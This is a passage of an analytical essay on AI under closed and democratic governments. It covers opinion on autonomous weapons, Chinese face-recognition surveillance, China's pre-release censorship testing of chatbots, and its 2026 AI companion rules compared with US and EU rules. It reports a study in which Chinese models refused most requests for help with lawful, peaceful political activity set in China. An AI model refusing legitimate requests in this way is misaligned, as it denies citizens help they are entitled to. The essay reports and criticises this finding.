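People who scored higher on these questions were more likely to prefer the human pilot. But the link weakened when the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians, which means many people who cared about dignity cared more about the civilians. The evidence for the dignity objection is therefore limited. The measure is also crude, since someone can want terrorists treated decently without having any view about drones.

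In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones in terms of human dignity, although 41 per cent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. The 71 per cent may include people who consider both drones degrading. Lushenko (2025) notes in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that campaigners made that complaint about remote warfare in general in 2024, warning that it reduces its targets "to data points". Many Americans evidently dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill but do not connect that dislike to the philosophers' idea of dignity. One participant wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands."

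Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann later ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Mind over Metal*). They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries, but information about risk changed people's minds in a similar way in all four, and the type of enemy had no significant effect (Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*).

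The similar response to risk counts against one version of the claim, that Germans and Americans object on principle while the Chinese object only on practical grounds. If that were true, news about accuracy should have changed Chinese views more, but it apparently did not.

### Whether people in China answer freely

A Chinese citizen who answers an online survey cannot be sure who will see the answers. Foreign organisations must use licensed firms for surveys in China, and surveys on social questions need official approval.

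People there do hide some opinions. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick demonstrated this with list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true for them, but not which ones. Half the respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with that statement, without anyone having to admit it. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments.

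In China, a question about battlefield AI is less dangerous to answer than one about the Communist Party, and few people in any of the nine countries in the 2026 survey refused to answer the military questions. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people who gave no rating had not yet formed a view. That is plausible for France, but in China the low number of refusals is weaker evidence that people answered freely, because someone who is afraid is more likely to give a safe answer than to refuse conspicuously.

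It is also hard to know which answer Chinese respondents consider safe. If they think the army wants autonomous weapons, they will play down any objection, and real opposition in China will be higher than the polls show. But in April 2018 China told UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, so the 60 per cent who opposed them that winter may have been repeating the official line.

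Some of the agreement may come from habit instead of fear. China is a one-party state, yet 905 of the 1,000 Chinese respondents rated whether AI helps political parties communicate with voters, compared with 789 in Britain, and the Chinese average was a favorable 5.04. Chinese respondents also gave the fully autonomous system an average rating of 4.98, the same as their average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Taiwanese respondents, who have no reason to fear a pollster, contradicted themselves in a similar way. They agreed on average that military force is never justified and also that Taiwan should do everything, including using force, to prevent an attack. If people in both places tend to agree with whatever they read, comparing China with Taiwan is safer than comparing China with Germany, and the Chinese and Taiwanese results are almost the same.

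There is much less evidence about other closed societies. The 2018 poll included 500 people in Russia, and none of these studies of military AI covered Saudi Arabia or North Korea.

### Whether opinion reaches the government

Public opposition did not constrain the democracies either. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the United States and Britain, like Russia, worked against a ban on autonomous weapons, although majorities in all three countries opposed the weapons in 2018. Public opinion still has some effect on elected politicians. In an experiment by Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia, British members of parliament changed their views on a foreign policy question after seeing polling about it.

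Chinese leaders also watch public opinion, and they sometimes give way when it becomes visible. In late November 2022, people in several cities protested against the country's Covid lockdowns, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of the rules. But everyone in those cities had lived under the lockdowns, whereas few people would ever encounter an autonomous weapon or know that their army had one.

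Even a government that followed the polls might not hold back on autonomous weapons for long. *Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that the American public will support them if they prove better than people at telling soldiers from civilians.

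## What rulers of closed societies want from AI and fear from it

If public opinion does little to restrain a government, its use of AI depends mainly on what its rulers want and fear. Rulers of closed societies badly want to know who is organising against them, so surveillance is the best evidence for the claim.

### Unrest and face recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether repression and innovation feed each other in China. The four economists combined three sets of records:

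- 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China that news media reported between 2014 and 2020
- nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between public security bodies and face-recognition companies
- the software that 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies registered with the government

In a 2018 contract, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

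Police bought more face-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures usually vary, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as rapid growth, could have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which does not depend on local politics, to isolate the effect of unrest. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain affected whether people in a given place protested too. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

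Differences in weather also made it possible to check whether the technology worked. Where the police's stock of face-recognition AI was one standard deviation larger, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. For a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no detectable difference. The result for AI without cameras is weaker, because it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the calculation.

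The contracts then helped the companies. Within two years, a company that won its first police contract after a quarter of high unrest had released about ten extra software products, a rise of nearly 49 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The company also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places did less for innovation. So a government that fears unrest buys AI, the AI reduces unrest, and the companies then have more products to offer.

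Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They counted software releases, many of which were probably modest improvements, and the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time. They also studied only China. They mention the American military research that led to the internet, since democratic governments stimulate innovation with security spending too.

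### How far the data advantage goes

Part of the companies' gain probably came from data. Face-recognition software is trained on images of faces, which police have in large numbers, and a company can reuse what it learns from police footage in a product for shops. A state that films people without asking anyone's permission can therefore give its companies data that a state bound by privacy law would have to withhold. In earlier work, three of the four economists found that government data helped Chinese contractors develop commercial products.

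A company in a democracy can also collect pictures of people's faces without their permission. Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than 30 billion pictures from websites and sold police, including many American departments, the ability to search them. Several European regulators fined it.

Closed societies have a data advantage in face recognition, but their advantage in general AI is much more doubtful. Police footage is of little use for training a language model, which learns mostly from text. Censorship may even put these societies at a disadvantage, because their citizens write less, and less honestly, about forbidden subjects.

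### Six surveillance systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) looked for features of AI systems that help governments repress people, and expected those features to differ greatly between regimes. They chose six systems that credibly used AI, served purposes such as surveillance or predictive policing, and had enough public documentation in English. The systems came from different kinds of regime, as classified by established democracy indexes.

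| System | Where and for what | Regime | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading number plates | Liberal democracy | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Electoral democracy | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Liberal democracy | The city dropped it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, identifying militants in Gaza | Electoral democracy | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
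| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang in China, policing | Closed autocracy | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, payment by face recognition | Electoral autocracy | Expanding |

These features turned up in democracies as well as autocracies. Several systems merged databases that the state had built for other purposes. Users also got around safeguards. American officers who search Flock Safety's records must enter a reason, but many enter something too vague to audit. Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender identified, checking only that the target was male.

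The regimes differed more in how much outsiders could learn about these systems and whether they could stop them. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and abandoned it. Independent researchers evaluated the British vans. Much less is public about the oversight of Lavender and the Chinese and Russian systems.

Closed states and democracies also used these systems for different purposes. According to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, Sfera had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents for protesting by 2022, and police arrested former protesters ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. In Xinjiang, cameras connected to the police platform ran software designed to pick out Uyghurs. The nearest democratic equivalent in severity is Lavender, which Israel used on people in Gaza, who cannot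 vote in Israeli elections. This fits Downes's finding that democracies at war do not spare foreign civilians.

Sania and colleagues left the study of features that restrain governments to future research, so their method could find repressive features in every regime but could not show that the regimes were equally dangerous. Because they hand-picked their six cases, the study also cannot show how common such systems are. The comparison refutes the idea that only illiberal states use AI in this way. Illiberal states may still face fewer obstacles when they do, and the fate of SlimmeCheck gives that claim some support.

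### Why rulers fear AI

The same rulers have their own reasons to limit AI. Woo (2025) reports in *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that Beijing considers AI crucial to the economy and the army but fears it could destabilise society.

Rulers' most obvious fear is that a model will produce forbidden statements. A censor can check a newspaper article once, before everyone reads it, but a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, and its developer cannot predict them all. In an early example, Microsoft's chatbot generated a message that its dream was to move to America.

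Censorship of people also depends heavily on fear. An editor who might lose his job will cut a risky paragraph before any official sees it, but nobody can frighten software. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that sanctions don't work on autonomous AI and that authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as democracies. He overstates the point, because officials can still threaten the company that runs an AI agent or shut down its servers. These measures work less well if the agent runs abroad, or if thousands of people have downloaded the model to their own computers. His argument is also legal theory and doesn't show what rulers think, and a ruler who distrusts his soldiers might even welcome a weapon that nobody can intimidate.

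Unemployment worries rulers because people without work share grievances. China's leadership apparently fears layoffs but wants automation more. In August 2023, after official youth unemployment passed 21 per cent, China stopped publishing the figure for several months. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised, as an example for others, a ruling that a company could not dismiss a man simply because AI had taken over his job. But in August 2025 the State Council had called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027.

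A successful AI company could also become a rival centre of power. Veitch quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that his company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". No Chinese executive is likely to say this about Beijing after what happened to Jack Ma. The Chinese government also has quieter ways to influence companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a seat on its board. Beraja and colleagues suggest that dependence may eventually protect such companies, because a ruler who needs their technology has a reason not to seize their property.

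### How China controls generative AI

China deals with forbidden speech by testing AI models before the public can use them. The Interim Measures of July 2023 set out the general duties, and technical documents explain how to comply, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first full version of these requirements, from February 2024, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A national standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. China has separate rules for AI companions.

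A provider has to go through five steps. The pass marks here come from the 2024 document, and a commercial guide by Tech Jacks Solutions lists most of the same marks for the current standard.

1. **Check the training data.** Staff examine at least 4,000 random items, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software then examines a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass.
2. **Prepare keywords and questions.** The test questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from inciting people to subvert state power to breaching privacy. At least 500 further questions are ones the model must refuse.
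3. **Test the model.** It must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 forbidden ones. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.
4. **File the results.** The provider submits its assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits for approval. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process.
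5. **Block forbidden requests in use.** A provider keeps its keyword list up to date and filters what users type. It must also cut off a user who asks improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes.

The regulator may demand more than the written minimum. People the Journal interviewed said it expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the party, according to Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). But CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures on companies that compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

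### What the models refuse

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested which requests Chinese models refuse. They wrote 216 requests in which a citizen asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and varied only the city names and the word for the government. When asked in English, four leading Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China and 24.0 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

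The models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people even in support of the government, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests just to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors similarly often leave criticism alone but remove posts that might lead people to organise.

Liu and colleagues cannot show that Chinese law caused these refusals. Four American models also refused more requests about China (22.9 per cent) than about foreign democracies (none). When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and other countries was much smaller, partly because the Chinese models more often steered users away without openly refusing. But the pattern is what one would expect of companies that must satisfy the party. Users abroad are also affected. *Controlling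 information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were questioned in Chinese through accounts located in New York. The chatbots repeated official wording when questions touched on one-party rule.

### The cost in capability

Complying with China's censorship rules takes AI companies time and staff, but counting a model's refusals does not measure lost ability. A model can refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still be excellent at mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available model on mathematics and programming tests. Axios declared in a 2024 headline that censorship was slowing China's AI, but American limits on chip exports may better explain any remaining gap between Chinese and American models.

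Two tests of R1 give a rough idea of how much censorship harms a model's performance. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained the model to answer questions it had avoided, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. If censorship had seriously damaged those abilities, removing it might have improved them. CrowdStrike, an American security company, did find damage when requests touched on forbidden subjects. R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19 per cent of cases when the request had no political content, and in about 27 per cent when it was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental side effect of the model's training.

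Both results come from companies, and neither shows what a developer loses by filtering the training data. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. On present evidence, the content rules look like a nuisance to Chinese developers and a much smaller handicap than the headline suggests.

### Whether AI deepens a ruler's ignorance

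*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI can make autocrats more ignorant of their own countries. A democratic government learns of its mistakes from elections, protests and newspapers. In an autocracy, people hide what they think and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A ruler may hope to learn the truth from AI without the risks of free speech. But the AI is trained on the same distorted data, and because its answers look objective, he trusts them more than he would trust a nervous official. The policies he bases on those answers then produce more fear and worse data.

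The political scientist Eddie Yang found some evidence for this in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a study of automated censorship in China. The more past repression and censorship there was, the less accurately the software identified what to censor, because people had left fewer honest statements for it to learn from. It did worst in crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but text from freer societies helped.

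Liu and colleagues see a similar loss in chatbots. The four Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising, although three of them correctly classified 95 per cent of such requests as involving none. Rulers who tolerate some criticism learn from it about corrupt officials and failed policies, and a refusal discards that information. This slightly overstates the loss, because the company still has the user's question and could pass it on. But a user who knows that a few improper questions will get him cut off may stop asking.

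Better monitoring can reduce a ruler's ignorance, as Chinese pollution data show. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and officials had reasons to make it look good. When the central government installed automatic monitors, reported levels of coarse particles rose immediately by 35 per cent, according to a study by Michael Greenstone and colleagues. They rose because local officials could no longer adjust the numbers. The face-recognition systems in *AI-tocracy* seem to have helped the police for a similar reason, since a camera records who is in a square without relying on anyone's account.

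Both sides are probably right about different kinds of information. With sensors, a ruler can learn how dirty the air is, where people go and whom they meet without relying on anyone's honesty. But an empty square looks the same whether people are content or afraid. China's dense camera network did not prevent the protests against lockdowns in November 2022. AI can therefore make an autocrat much better at finding dissidents without helping him understand why they oppose him.

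### Limits that rulers can lift

Political control can delay a chatbot without protecting anyone's dignity. Kimi's refusal to help with a lawful petition hurt the citizen who wanted to be heard. Some of the 31 risks do concern individual rights, and the standard directs companies to keep ethnic discrimination out of their models' answers, but police cameras in Xinjiang sort people by ethnicity.

The state also limits these restrictions where it has other interests. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the rules on what a chatbot may say do not prevent a laboratory from building a more capable model for its own use. The regulator had already given way to companies in 2023 by relaxing its demand for accuracy.

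Entrepreneurs have seen the same flexibility. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's success with R1, Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with the heads of private companies. DeepSeek's founder attended, and Jack Ma sat in the front row. Ma had no more legal right to criticise regulators than when he did so in a 2020 speech. Xi wanted private companies to invest and innovate, but he could easily withdraw his welcome.

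## Rules for AI that presents itself as a person

China's general rules for generative AI mainly cover the content chatbots may produce. In 2026 the government also began to regulate the attachments people form to them. On 10 April the internet regulator and four other agencies, including the police ministry, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. Because these measures apply to companion services, they are the most direct test of whether a closed society lets AI present itself as a person without restraint.

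### What the measures require

The measures cover services, such as virtual girlfriends, that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking, and that offer the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

According to a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers have these main duties:

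- They must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must not pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. If a user shows signs of dependence, a pop-up must repeat that the content comes from AI.
- They must not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a mode with parental controls.
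- They must warn older users prominently about risks and respond to their requests for help.
- If a user seems suicidal or faces a serious financial loss, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- They must not train models on sensitive personal information from chats without the user's separate consent.

In the full text of China's rules, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, but Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes it as applying to users who show signs of dependence.

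Providers must also assess the security of a service and file a report with the provincial regulator. They must do this when they launch the service, when new technology changes it significantly, when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when it might threaten national security or the public interest. App stores must check these filings before listing an app.

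Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities begin with a warning and a deadline. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. An order to close a service would matter much more to a company as large as ByteDance than a fine of this size.

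### From the draft to the final text

The regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025 and invited comments. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* contains an English translation. Officials loosened several of its requirements in the final text:

- The draft covered "emotional interactions" in general. The final text covers only continuing ones and lists the exempt services.
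- The draft required separate consent before a company trained a model on any of a user's chats. The final text requires it only for sensitive personal information.
- When a user spoke openly of suicide, the draft made a human employee take over the conversation. The final text leaves the form of help to the provider.
- The draft forbade services to imitate an elderly user's relatives, and it let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. The final text contains neither provision.

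In other places, the final text is stricter than the draft. The draft would have allowed minors to use emotional companions with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for all minors. It also adds fines.

Several changes match published objections, though it isn't known whose comments persuaded the officials. In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) predicted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the regulator would soften the consent requirement, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. They also cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who feared that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private chat could make a crisis worse. Two Chinese lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), suggested in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition.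 Geopolitechs described a hypothetical 16-year-old whose parents get years of the teenager's chats with a virtual companion erased.

As in 2023, the regulator relaxed a rule that was costly for companies but kept its ideological requirements. Companies regained most of their training data, which must still conform to "socialist core values".

The definition remains vague after the changes. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards, proposed counting a conversation as emotional if it meets two of three conditions: the AI actively recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its answers, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. Zhang Linghan, an AI law specialist at the China University of Political Science and Law, told 南都N视频, a Guangzhou newspaper's video service, that when the measures took effect, providers still had no numerical standard for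 when they were encouraging addiction or had to step in (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026).

### What companies withdrew

The largest companies went further than the rules required. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Alibaba's Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Both apps let users create a character with its own personality and talk to it for months. In early July the two companies announced they would close this feature on 15 July. Tencent had already removed it from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. All three companies kept their general assistants running.

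The measures do not forbid adults to have virtual boyfriends. Zhang thought the companies had closed the feature because users had created too many characters to check, and any of them might have turned from a tool into a companion. Tian Feng, a technology commentator, also saw a business reason, since the big platforms were moving towards paid work tools and would lose little by cutting off a source of legal risk.

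The shutdown hurt some users deeply. A woman whose boyfriend had died in a car crash at the end of June built a character with his voice and their shared memories. Four days after she finished it, she received the closure notice. She told the magazine 中国新闻周刊 that she felt she had lost him again (*擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026). A 24-year-old user named Li compared the shutdown to being "forced to be separated by our parents" (Fortune, 2026).

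Apps built only for companionship mostly stayed open. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app Maoxiang. Both Maoxiang and Xingye, an app made by the Shanghai company MiniMax, continue with tighter limits and age checks. Miaoshi, an app linked to the games company NetEase, closed completely, according to *Koniec z miłością do chatbota?* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The article describes a 25-year-old doctoral student who instead built a private connection to Claude, which is not officially available in China. She reaches it through software that gets around the national firewall.

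### How far the authorities enforced the measures

Chinese regulators began to act before the measures took effect. In the spring of 2026, reporters for 南都N视频 tested several companion apps and found characters that told users who appeared to be schoolchildren that it was never too early for love. The local regulator in Hangzhou then had one of the apps, EchoMe, removed from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another, MoMood, suspended its service in May. Tian said officials in Shanghai had removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. In April, the national regulator penalised three platforms for failing to label AI content. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) names Maoxiang (as "Cat Box") among them.

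Enforcement after 15 July looks patchier. Reporters who returned to an app called Miaowu found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a girl of 16. On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reported that AI characters with vulgar or suggestive content were among the campaign's first targets. No fine under the new measures seems to be public yet.

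By September users were seeing the reminders. A student in Wuhan said pop-ups now showed her how long she had been chatting, according to *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. But a ninth-grade girl in the same article described using an app's adult mode, which has no time limit, and sending a favourite character more than 1,000 messages in one session. Chinese companies, unlike American ones, can check a user's identity number, but a child can register with a parent's.

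### American and European rules

The United States has no federal rule comparable to China's. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Nearly a year later, as Just Security notes, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. California and New York have passed their own laws on companion chatbots. The EU has no separate law on them, but parts of its AI Act apply.

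| Duty | China | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2026 | January 2026 | November 2025 | February 2025 (bans), August 2026 (disclosure) |
| Tell users they are talking to AI | Always | If a reasonable person might be misled | At the start and every three hours | Unless it is obvious |
| Remind users to take a break or watch the time | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | No | No |
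| Avoid creating emotional dependence | Yes, for all ages | No | No | Only where manipulation, or exploiting a weakness such as age, is likely to cause significant harm |
| Keep minors from romantic chatbots | Yes | No, but limits on sexually explicit content | No general ban in the 2025 law | No specific rule |
| Respond to suicidal users | Help them and alert a contact | Refer them to crisis services | Refer them to crisis services | No specific rule |
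| Submit an assessment before launch | Yes | No | No | Not for ordinary companions |
| Main enforcement | Regulators | Lawsuits by injured users | State attorney general | National authorities |

The American rules are still changing. New York passed another law on minors and chatbots in October 2026. Laws due to take effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027 will restrict some tricks that keep minors talking, such as messages in which a character acts abandoned. No American state yet protects adults with anything like China's general duty not to encourage dependence.

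The EU bans manipulative AI only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Geopolitechs thinks a companion designed to hook its users would clearly break this ban, but expecting the service to cause loneliness may not be enough to meet the harm condition. The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems do not automatically cover companions, and the European Parliament approved a delay to many of those duties in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). But EU fines for banned practices can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than China's maximum.

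### A 15-year-old in three cities

Suppose a boy of 15 spends three hours a day talking to a chatbot that plays his girlfriend.

In Shanghai, the provider may not offer him this service. It must take effective steps to identify him as a minor and switch him to the minors' mode. He could still use a human-like service that isn't romantic, and at 15 he wouldn't need his parents' consent. His parents could, however, receive alerts, see an outline of his use, block characters and limit his spending. If he uses his father's identity number to get access, the provider will treat him as an adult and remind him of the time after two hours of continuous use.

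In Los Angeles, the boy's romance with the AI is legal. If the company knows he is a minor, it must tell him that he is talking to AI and remind him to take a break after three continuous hours. An hour before school and two at night would not trigger the reminder. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the AI from producing sexually explicit images or telling him to engage in sexual conduct. It needs a procedure for responding to suicidal users, but the procedure need not include alerting his parents. Because the extra duties towards minors apply only if the company knows his age, it has some reason not to ask. If a violation injures him, however, his family can sue the company directly.

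In Berlin, the provider must make sure the boy knows he is talking to AI. The AI Act does not forbid romantic chat or require breaks from it, but a character that exploited his age to get money from him might fall under the ban on manipulation. German youth-protection law requires providers to restrict pornography to verified adults. Under EU data-protection law as it applies in Germany, a company that relies on consent to process the data of a user under 16 needs a parent's agreement. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority stopped the American companion service Replika from processing Italian users' data, partly because it failed to check ages, and later fined its maker 5 million euros.

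China's written rules give the boy the strongest protection, but he might still go on chatting in all three cities. The ninth-grader in Global Times did so in China. ČT24's *Apple stáhl z obchodu AI společníka Talkie. Mladistvým posílal sexuálně laděné zprávy* reports that, according to New York's attorney general, an account registered to a 14-year-old gained access to sexual role-play on the American service Character.AI. Democracies are also moving in China's direction. Global Times notes that Britain has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer sexual or romantic content.

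### Why China acted

Officials say they want to protect users. According to 程's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), the regulator explained the measures by citing risks to minors, information security, and people's lives and health, and said such services could worsen ethical problems. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. Policy discussions in China also frequently cite the Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. The government has limited minors' video games for years, so its concern about addiction is older than AI companions.

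Some of the official reasons are openly ethical. Li Qiangzhi, of a research institute under the industry ministry, said one aim of the draft was to uphold human dignity, and the final text bans verbal abuse that damages it. That same spring, ten government departments issued rules on ethics review. The law-firm study *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) treats these rules as part of the same policy. Organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects that affect people's emotions or behaviour need outside expert review.

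Others suspect the government is worried about births. China recorded fewer births in 2025 than in any year since the People's Republic was founded. The doctoral student with the private connection to Claude said her virtual boyfriend had made her less interested in finding a partner and she hoped AI would replace men. Liang Ge, a sociologist at the University of Manchester, told Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc hạn chế các mối quan hệ tình cảm AI* that China has reason to worry about young people who replace dating with digital relationships.

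A wish to protect minors explains the pattern of the rules much better than worry about births does. The measures do not mention births or marriage. They bar a 15-year-old from having a virtual partner but allow it for adults in their twenties, the group that a government concerned mostly about births would have restricted first. In August 2025 the State Council had called for faster development of companion AI, and the measures encourage its use for childcare and for company in old age. Worry about births may well have made officials more willing to write that a service must not aim to replace social contact.

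Political control is easier to find in the text. The list of forbidden content starts with threats to national security and includes "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. But the general rules for generative AI already banned most such content, so political control cannot be the main reason for the new ones. Social stability probably matters more, since the regulator also wants to stop chatbots from stirring up conflict between groups and leading people into serious financial losses.

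*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University study of the draft, describes a difference in approach that fits these motives. American law lets users decide what form their relationship with the AI takes and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and build social values into the product. This contrast is accurate for adults. The Chinese approach also lets officials decide which attachments are healthy, which many Americans would consider none of the state's business.

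### Protection from companies and from the state

Closed societies can regulate human-like AI, as China does with companion services. It restricts how companies may affect adults' emotions more than any American state does, and it accepted losses to its own AI companies to do so.

China's measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't protect everyone whom Chinese companies serve. MiniMax also makes Talkie, a companion app for users abroad, which had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026. In November, according to *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (Singh, 2026), journalists found that Talkie's characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children, and Apple removed the app from its store worldwide. California's law is also local, so this limit is not unique to China, but it does not suggest a concern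 for every person's dignity.

Chinese scholars can criticise the measures in print. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures define vulnerable people too crudely, by age, and should also consider a user's mental state. Users who lost their AI companions complained online in large numbers. But neither the scholars nor the users can ask an independent court to strike the measures down for intruding on private life.

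The state also keeps its own access to users' private lives. A provider has to analyse intimate conversations to notice that a user is dependent or suicidal. The measures forbid providers to share these conversations with third parties without the user's clear consent, except where the law provides otherwise, and China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the security services. A man in Shanghai who tells his virtual girlfriend that he despises the local party secretary is therefore protected against advertisers but hardly at all against the police. American police can also obtain chat logs, but they normally need a warrant from a judge.

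## Autonomous weapons and the ruler who distrusts soldiers

A ruler who fears his own army has a reason to replace soldiers with machines. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, delivered in Washington on 14 December 2015, Work (2015) hypothesized that authoritarian regimes see people as untrustworthy "weaknesses in the machine" and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

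Karp expects America's adversaries to press ahead because nothing holds them back, whereas Work thinks they will do so because they have a stronger motive than elected leaders have. If Work is right, closed societies would automate their armies further than democracies even if both had the same moral objections.

### Work's Soviet evidence

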